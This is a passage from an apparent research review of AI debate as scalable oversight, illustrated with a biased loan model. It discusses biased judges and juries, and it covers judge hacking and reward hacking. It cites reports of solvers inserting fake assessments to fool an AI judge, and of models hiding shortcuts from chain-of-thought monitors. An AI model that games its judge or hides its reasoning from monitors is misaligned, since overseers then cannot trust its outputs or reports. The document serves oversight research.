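Shi and colleagues also report that people with a strong general tendency towards confirmation bias spent less time on opposing arguments when using the search tool, and that the debate system seemed to weaken this pattern. The evidence for this effect is slight, with p values of .085 for reading time and .150 for the number of times people's eyes rested on the text.

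None of the eight questions had an official right answer, so the study measured attention and persuasion, not accuracy. A plain list of arguments for and against did as well as a staged debate, which suggests that any benefit from hearing both sides may not require the sides to argue with each other.

### What debate has to beat

Michael and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues all used assigned consultancy as their baseline, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* limits its summary of debate's advantage to comparisons with assigned consultancy.

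Rahman and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate how much this condition matters. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the consultant argues for the right answer, $a_R$ the judges' accuracy in those cases, and $a_W$ their accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one. Overall accuracy is then

$$A=q\,a_R+(1-q)\,a_W$$

In the COVID-19 study, the judges' final answer was right in 183 of the 218 sessions with a correct consultant ($a_R \approx 0.84$) and in 86 of the 230 with an incorrect one ($a_W \approx 0.37$). With $q$ close to one half, $A$ is 60 per cent, as the researchers reported.

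Suppose the consultant could choose its own answer, as in open consultancy, and judges responded to it in the same way. Consultancy would match debate's 70.1 per cent once the consultant was right about 70 per cent of the time. If the consultant was right 90 per cent of the time, judges would reach 79 per cent. By a similar calculation, Michael and colleagues' human consultants would need to be right roughly 86 per cent of the time for consultancy to match debate.

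These are estimates because neither group ran open consultancy. People might trust a consultant more if they knew it had chosen its own answer. Mistakes a system makes on its own may also be harder to spot than errors it is told to defend. Even so, a ten-point advantage over assigned consultancy is no reason to expect debate to beat an ordinary chatbot that is usually right.

Even so, some researchers think assigned consultancy is the right test. A commenter discussing the post *When does debate help a weak judge* granted that open consultancy seems more realistic in some ways, but argued that oversight research needs to cover the adversarial case. On this view, oversight is meant to catch a system that may be trying to mislead its judge, and an experiment with a mostly honest adviser doesn't test whether oversight can do that.

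Both baselines matter to the bank because overall accuracy hides a trade-off. The comparison of the two formats below assumes a system that is right on 900 of 1,000 claims. It also assumes that judges behave as they did in the COVID-19 study and are equally accurate after a debate whichever answer is true.

| | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the judge catches, out of 100 | 37 | 70 |
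| Right answers the judge rejects, out of 900 | 145 | 269 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 793 | 701 |

Debate would catch 33 more errors but also reject about 125 more correct answers. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if a missed error meant an unlawful refusal and a false alarm meant only a second look at a file, but not if the judge's verdict were final. A researcher who reports only overall accuracy can't tell the bank whether to accept the tradeoff.

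A bank would also want to compare debate with giving the officer the same evidence without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues made this comparison and found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw only a neutral selection of quotations, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the evidence presented with them.

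In all of these debates, the participants could argue more or less as they liked within a word limit. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this free-form format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. None of the experiments used the stricter protocols that theorists designed against obfuscated arguments, so they are poor evidence for or against those protocols. Free-form debate also leaves room for rhetoric. In the detective-story debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, changes in the style of argument drew human judges towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

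### From true claims to biased decisions

In the experiments whose questions had right answers, judges had to decide which of two statements was true. To score the verdicts, the researchers needed an answer key, which they took from a story, a scientific paper or their own research. A judge looking for bias instead has to work out why a model reached its decision.

Rerunning the loan model without the temple sentence would answer that question, whereas confirming applicant B's debt figure would not. Researchers could build an experiment around such reruns by collecting refusals from a loan model, including some that turn into approvals when one sentence is removed. Two debaters with access to the model would argue over whether the sentence mattered, and a loan officer would decide. The officers' verdicts would show whether debate helps people recognise the biased refusals without making them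 suspicious of all the others.

Such an experiment should adjust for how rare bias is in practice if it uses equal numbers of biased and unbiased refusals. Suppose that religion made the difference in 60 of the bank's 340 refusals, and that officers were right 70 per cent of the time about both kinds. They would identify 42 of the biased refusals and wrongly accuse the model of bias in 84 of the other 280, so two-thirds of their accusations would be false.

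The comparison group should see the results of the paired tests in a simple table, with no debate. If those officers did as well as the ones who saw a debate, the benefit would have come from the tests rather than the debate. The debaters might still have helped by working out which sentence to test. The researchers could measure that separately by hiding the planted feature from everyone and counting how often a debater found it.

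## When the judge is biased

A debate can expose a model's bias and still end in the wrong verdict, because a biased judge may reject the right argument. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argued that debate's success depends on facts about human judgment that only experiments with people can establish. They described debate as an amplifier. If judges correct for a bias once someone points it out, their verdicts could become unbiased. But if they welcome any statement that confirms the bias, debates could become even more biased, because the debaters would learn to supply such statements.

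If this is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and did not know which side of it people are on. They also thought the threshold might vary widely between questions.

Suppose the challenger in the loan debate proves that the temple sentence caused the model to refuse application B. One officer considers religion irrelevant and overturns the refusal. Another believes that people who attend a temple every week give away too much money, and sees the same evidence as a good reason to refuse. The debate reveals the model's bias to both officers, but the second officer shares that bias.

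### How prior beliefs affect verdicts

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) measured people's beliefs about eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then asked the same people to rate an argument for each claim. Some arguments were good, while others contradicted themselves or merely appealed to an authority.

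People rated the good arguments above the others, so they could tell the difference. They also rated arguments higher when they already believed the claim, and the largest effect of belief was bigger than the largest effect of quality. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne et al., 2026) found a similar pattern among 840 British adults, who rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants.

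A judge's prior belief can be a good reason to doubt a conclusion, but it is a poor way to tell whether an argument contradicts itself. The belief does the most harm when it is false, which is also when the judge most needs the debate.

AI judges can be biased too. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges gave bare assertions 6 or 7 points out of 7 for persuasiveness when the assertions matched what the judges had learned in training. They gave well-written arguments for the opposing view 1 or 2 points, even when told to judge only the rhetoric.

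Judges can also go wrong without having a strong opinion. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, Irving and Askell found that a layperson sided with the lying debater because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In their second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

### Debaters who out-argue experts

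*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, a person rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

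The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

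These conversations had no opposing side, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An opponent could point out the false claims but would struggle to answer 37 of them in the same space. Word limits, such as the 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates, should therefore help an honest debater.

When the researchers contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not help a debate judge, who gives a verdict as soon as the debate ends.

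### Debaters who take the judge's side

An AI system that knows the judge's views can also choose its side to match them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with four models and 145 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion that the models had answered consistently. For each question, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own answer and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched when they weren't given the description.

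The original debate protocol lets both AI debaters give the same answer. If both lean towards what the judge, such as a loan officer, already thinks, neither argues for the alternative. Assigning them opposite sides prevents this, but one debater may then have to defend a position it considers false.

The models were also less persuasive when they switched sides and argued against their own answers than when they defended them. But the judge in these debates was another AI model told to be objective, not the character in the description, so the experiment doesn't show whether switching would have helped persuade a judge who really held those views.

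Over repeated trials of the same question, the AI judge chose the same side 78 to 86 per cent of the time on average, depending on the format, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs drove many of these verdicts, though one side may have had the better case on some questions. The judge also tended to favour whichever debater spoke second. Researchers can remove that advantage by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the judge their arguments in both orders.

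### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Debaters can't exploit a judge whose mistakes are random. If a judge has a 90 per cent chance of being right on every question, the honest debater wins nine times in ten whichever question the debate ends on, so honesty is still the best strategy during training.

Another judge is always right on 90 per cent of questions and always wrong on the other 10 per cent. Both judges would score about 90 per cent on a random test. But suppose a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to any of 20 final questions, each of which independently has a 10 per cent chance of being one that the second judge gets wrong. The chance that at least one of them is a losing question for the truth is

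$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The second judge could therefore reach the wrong verdict in most such debates despite doing well on the test. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right is called judge hacking. In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) describes the danger as debaters steering arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots".

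In the calculation, the dishonest debater has complete control over where the dispute ends. A real opponent would resist this, and in many protocols the opponent chooses which step to challenge. But the first debater still decides how to divide the argument into steps, and so has some influence over what the judge eventually sees.

In the loan example, an officer might consistently fail to recognise a postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. A debater trained on that officer's verdicts could learn to defend refusals by citing the neighbourhood. It would not need to understand why this works or intend to deceive anyone.

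### A judge who is wrong on a fixed share of questions

In 2025, Irving proposed a way to make debate tolerate such errors, in a post for UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. He assumed that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If $H(x)$ is the judge's answer to question $x$, $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error rate allowed for, the assumption is

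$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl(H(x)\text{ is wrong}\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

One debater, the proponent, tries to establish a claim, and an opponent tries to refute it. The opponent also gets a new power. It chooses a rule $R$ that marks certain questions, and it can replace the judge's answer to any question for which $R(x)=1$. It can't mark more than the same small fraction:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl(R(x)=1\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

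If the judge's errors would let a false claim win, the opponent can use this power to correct them. The opponent can also overturn correct answers, so a true claim wins only if its argument would survive any set of errors of that size. This result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving was less sure how much of it would hold for realistic ones.

The bank's paired test shows how this would work. Suppose the proponent claims that the loan model is biased against people who attend a temple, and the judge has to read the decisions in each of 1,000 pairs and say whether they differ. The correct answers give the earlier split of 60 to 20. If $\mu$ weights each pair equally and $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, the opponent can overturn ten answers. Its best move is to reverse the direction of ten of the 60, which makes the split 50 to 30. McNemar's statistic is then $19^2/80$,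 or about 4.5, still above the threshold of 3.84, so the claim survives. If $\varepsilon$ were 2 per cent, the opponent could make the split 40 to 40, and the claim would fail.

The opponent's rule has to cover every question that might come up, so it may be far too large to write down. Irving suggested freezing a copy of the opponent at the start of the debate and asking the copy, for each question, whether to overturn the judge. The copy is reset after every question so that it applies one consistent rule. Sampling questions from $\mu$ shows whether it overturns too many answers. However, the copy has to work out in advance a great deal that it might need later.

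### Which questions the error rate covers

The model doesn't specify which distribution $\mu$ should be, and Irving presented this as an unsolved problem. $\mu$ could be the distribution of questions people normally face, or of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

Suppose loan officers err on 1 per cent of ordinary files. Trained debaters could still send most of their disputes into that 1 per cent, so the rate would be a poor guide to how often the officers err in debates. Researchers can run the trained debaters and record the final question in each debate. But they would then have to assume that the judge is accurate on those questions, which may be very unlike anything people have answered before. More training could also change the questions.

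In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify $\varepsilon$ by experiment, since many questions people would want the judge to answer have no known answers. He also offered a pessimistic analogy in which an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the judge, and the debate is about whether one particular program stops. The answers relevant to that program concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so the opponent could overturn all of those answers. The proponent could then win only by proving its case without the oracle.

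The same thing can happen to the paired test. If $\mu$ covers a million different questions with equal weight, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per cent lets the opponent overturn 10,000 answers. That is enough to overturn all 1,000 answers about the loan pairs, and the proponent's evidence would then have no effect, however strong it was.

Irving replied that, for some questions, developers can compare the judge's answers with more accurate ones from larger teams with more expertise and time. That gives "some purchase" on the error rate if $\mu$ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the work can tolerate, and the judge's real error rate may be higher.

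### What a safety case would need to assume

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use. Their system carries out AI research and learns to be honest through debate. Much of the argument depends on the judge's errors, because one of its key assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates produce.

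The argument compares debate with an ideal process that would expand every possible argument and ask a judge about each one. If debate gives nearly the same answers as that process, and the process is mostly right, then the system is mostly right too. For the process to be mostly right, people's systematic errors must be limited. An AI model would stand in for people during most of the training, so its errors in imitating them must be limited too. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training.

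They have little evidence for either limit. Researchers could use trial debates to compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but accuracy there might not carry over to questions without known answers. On those questions, they could look for familiar biases and still miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, either. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. One improvement they suggest is to let debaters block types of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

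Their scenario also excludes questions that involve value judgments, and they expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. A dispute about whether a bank treated a religious applicant fairly does involve value judgments, so it is more exposed to those biases.

### The arithmetic of juries

Developers could try to find better judges. Irving and Askell hoped to identify "superjudges", similar to the amateurs who outperformed many professionals in forecasting tournaments. But selecting them requires questions with known answers, and skill on those questions may not transfer to the ones that matter.

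Another option is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. In his talk abstract, Voudouris calls juries a partial remedy because they help when the jurors' errors are fairly independent but can amplify a bias the jurors share.

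Condorcet's jury theorem explains both effects. If $n$ judges vote independently, $n$ is odd and each judge is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Type of question | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| Question that triggers a shared bias | 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |

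If one question in ten triggers the bias, a single judge is right 58 per cent of the time overall and a jury of seven 66.8 per cent. The jury would therefore look better in an evaluation that reported only the average. But if the debaters can steer every dispute to a question that triggers the bias, the single judge is right 40 per cent of the time and the jury only 29 per cent. With these numbers, the jury is better as long as fewer than half of the disputes end on such a question.

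### When jurors make the same mistakes

Jurors who tend to err on the same questions add little to one another's judgment, even without a debater steering them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by asking the same AI model several times which of two replies was better. The correlation between jurors' errors was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

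They then predicted each jury's accuracy with a formula that gives every question its own probability $q$ of a correct vote. This probability varies between questions according to a beta distribution:

$$q\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(ps,\,(1-p)s\bigr),\qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Here $p$ is the average accuracy of one judge and $\rho$ is the correlation. When $\rho$ is near zero, $q$ is close to $p$ on every question, and a jury does as well as Condorcet's formula predicts. When $\rho$ is near one, either all the judges are right or all of them are wrong on almost every question. For seven judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 64.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.2, and 60.4 per cent at 0.7, where the six extra judges add less than half a percentage point.

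On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the predictions had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed the votes were independent. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. If its votes had been independent, a jury of five would have been right only about 43 per cent of the time, so the correlation between votes also prevented a loss of accuracy.

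Even juries that combined different models also did worse than they would have if their members had judged independently. A bank that puts three loan officers on a jury should likewise ask whether they share the same training, lending manual and view of the neighbourhood.

### Voting and discussion in practice

Carro and colleagues grouped human judges into panels in their 2026 experiments on people with true or false prior beliefs, and combined the judges' individual verdicts after the debate. With a simple vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When more confident judges got more weight, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both increases were statistically significant.

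Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges who had read a debate on the question were right 61.3 per cent of the time, so weighting the votes added about four percentage points and a simple vote added about one. The percentages are consistent with there being only 72 groups, which would be too few to measure differences of this size reliably.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. When people talked in groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. People who discussed the question with two AI models went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance. A bank that wants several opinions could therefore collect the officers' verdicts separately instead of holding a meeting.

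Discussion could make panels of AI judges less accurate. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which were assigned true or false beliefs. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer in 25.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.2 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

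The judges conformed to the majority more than they responded to the truth. In panels without a consensus rule, minority judges who held the correct answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while those who held a wrong answer switched to the correct one only 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, with minority judges giving up a correct answer 18.7 per cent of the time and adopting one 25.8 per cent of the time.

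In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The reason is unclear because the judges differed in both their invented backgrounds and their underlying models. Increasing panel size from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

The researchers fixed the statements for all these debates in advance, so the debaters couldn't search for the questions on which a panel was weakest. The results therefore don't show how well a jury would resist judge hacking.

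### Letting the systems settle the disagreement

If judges are easy to mislead, one option is to give them less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, replaces debate with an attempt to agree. Two AI systems that gave different answers to a question read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the specific premise or step where they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five turns, and a weaker AI model judges the result.

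The researchers used 620 very difficult exam questions on which exactly one of the two systems was right at the start. The judges averaged 62.1 per cent accuracy with this method, 57.0 per cent when they read separate arguments from each system, 49.2 per cent with debate, and 19.6 per cent with no help.

We can learn little about the judges from the improvement over debate, because the systems agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases and the judge accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. Neither the judge's biases nor its ability to catch mistakes made much difference. A judge who ignored the discussion and always chose the stronger system's answer in each pair would have averaged 64.6 per cent.

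The method was most useful with the weakest judges. With two stronger groups, debate did better by about three or four points, which fits Irving and Askell's idea that debate needs a judge above some threshold.

Letting the systems decide instead of the judge also requires trusting the systems. The researchers assume that both generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which the two agree on a wrong answer. If two loan models both mark down applicants who attend a temple, they may immediately agree on the refusal, and the officer would see only that they agree. But if they disagree, the search for a crux could lead to the question of whether the temple sentence changed the decision, which the officer could check with a rerun.

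## What training on the judge's verdict does to explanations and debates

A judge's mistake about one file makes one verdict wrong, but if developers train a model on that judge's verdicts, the mistake can affect everything the model writes afterwards, because training strengthens whatever the judge approved. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. When the scores come from a judge, reward hacking is usually judge hacking.

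### Approval can rise while accuracy falls

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school arithmetic problems. An AI judge read each solution without seeing the right answer, and the model received a higher reward when the judge was more confident in the solution. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. During training, one model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model about five times its size, accepted the solution.

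The damage depended heavily on the judge. With a judge of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the smaller model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 2 per cent, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62 to 100 per cent. A developer who watched only the judge's scores would have thought the model was improving. With a judge of seven billion parameters, accuracy stayed at 33 per cent and acceptance rose from 47 to 58 per cent. When Wang rewarded the model for matching the true answers instead, its accuracy ended at 32 per cent, so the fall to 2 per cent came from training on the judge's scores.

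Human raters have the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually wrong answers.

### When training penalises the stated reasoning

A developer who sees a model admit in its reasoning to taking a shortcut may want to penalise the admission. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

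Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

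Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start of training and did not mention 11 of them. If shortcuts then rose by 26 per cent, there would be 126, with about 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. This calculation is rough because the 26 per cent refers to telltale features, not confirmed shortcuts. Even so, a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

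Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. The wording stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Cheng adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, so the effect might differ in size in another company's models.

OpenAI researchers had warned of this in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read a second model's reasoning during coding tasks, which could catch far more reward hacking than watching only the second model's actions and outputs. However, they also found that models under enough training pressure learned to write reasoning that hid their intent, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Training on the monitor's findings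 can therefore remove the evidence the monitor relies on.

Scoring only the final output may not prevent this. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in toy environments, reports that when training penalised a model for mentioning a kind of cheating in its output, its reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. These early results suggest that if raters in the loan example marked down every explanation that mentioned religion, mentions of religion might also disappear from the unscored chain of thought.

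### Training a model to resist an influence or to admit it

Developers can also train a model to ignore the biasing influence itself. Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, collected a model's reasoning on ordinary questions. They then added something that might bias the answer, such as a user's suggestion, and trained the model to reason as it had without it. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo against one bias reduced biased reasoning by 86 per cent on new tasks. It also reduced other biases by an average of 37 per cent.

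The bank could use the same method by training its model to write about application B the same way it writes about application A. It would only need to know that the temple sentence should make no difference, not whether approving A was right. The method is limited because a model that judged both applicants badly would also pass. For a bias that nobody had thought to train against, a 37 per cent reduction would leave most of the bias.

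In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had affected its answer. They then trained it again, this time rewarding it for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6 per cent of its responses followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88 per cent for a model that had skipped the first stage and 99 per cent for one that had instead been trained to resist hints.

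These figures also show how little the training changed the influence. Let $i$ be the share of responses that a hint influenced and $v$ the share of those that admitted it. The share of silent influence is then

$$u=i(1-v)$$

The model trained to admit influences did so 94 per cent of the time, and the model without that training did so about 11 per cent of the time. With $u$ at 6 and 88 per cent respectively, $i$ is nearly 100 per cent for both, so both models followed the hints almost every time and differed in whether they admitted it. A later reward for following hints can undo training to resist them, as it did in the model that had learned to resist hints.

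### What AI judges do with a debate

Training requires more debates than people can read, so an AI model usually acts as the judge. Researchers have therefore tested AI judges before using their verdicts for training.

The 2024 benchmark by Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks, with debaters that were usually stronger than the judge. The judge was more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all nine. In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, one debater chose its answer and the other opposed it. Compared with open consultancy, the judge was slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Training on the judge's verdict would therefore reward fewer of the model's own mistakes with open debate.

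In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a second system helps a judge. One model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a critic chose whether to agree. A weaker judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. The baseline was open consultancy.

They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For each label, "right" and "wrong", let $TP$ be the number of times the judge correctly used that label, $FP$ the number of times it used the label incorrectly, and $FN$ the number of times it should have used the label but didn't. Then

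$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent, because it scores zero on the label "wrong".

The last two columns below give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer for itself.

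| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

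Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic. Because these two problems appeared together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. A simpler prompt cut the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points.

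*When does debate help a weak judge* gives two examples of the difference in behaviour. In one, a program had to build a branching diagram with a requested total size. It rejected some impossible totals but not others. Working alone, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that with three points the smallest possible total is 5, so the program should reject a request for 3. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

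In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, wrongly stating that the program had a special rule for zero.

If the challenger reports that the model approves B when the temple sentence is removed, a loan officer can look up the rerun or simply note that the two systems disagree about religion. The officer uses the challenger's evidence only by looking up the rerun.

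Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged. A bank that wanted help with individual files might therefore need only one independent critique per file. But nobody had trained these critics to win the judge's verdict, and such training can change what they write.

### A solver, a critic and a judge that never learns

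Early attempts to train debaters had not clearly improved judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. Its debaters were assigned opposite answers to questions about long passages. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested debate in a setting closer to how developers might use it. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward.

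Their training worked as follows:

1. A solver reads a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution and argues against it.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. One model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles with different instructions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept unchanged throughout. The judge alone solved 66.7 per cent of the test problems. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it.

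For comparison, the researchers trained one solver without a critic and another with the true answers as its reward. The solver without a critic learned to hack the judge. It used an authoritative tone and unexplained shortcuts, and it inserted text made to look like another participant's assessment. By 30 per cent through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained these fake assessments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

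Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let $a$ be the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Let $p$ be the share of all solutions that are right and $q$ the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. Then

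$$MCC=(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, giving an MCC of 0.61. If the solver learns to make wrong solutions look better and the judge accepts 240 of them instead of 90, the approval rate rises from 72 to 87 per cent while the MCC falls to 0.14. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

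### Where the 45 per cent comes from

Each method reached a different peak accuracy on problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| AI judge with critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

True answers beat the judge alone by 4.67 points, and adding the critic gained 2.11 of them:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

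The critic thus recovered about 45 per cent of what the solver lost by learning from a judge instead of from true answers. This percentage is less certain than the ranking of the methods, because the researchers trained with true answers only once. If that run had peaked one point lower, the figure would have been 57 per cent, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37 per cent. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overstated because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

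After accuracy peaked, it declined without a critic but levelled off with one. This difference matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right moment. A method whose accuracy holds after the peak is much safer for that developer.

Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three runs without a critic used different random seeds, but none used the lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning. Slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

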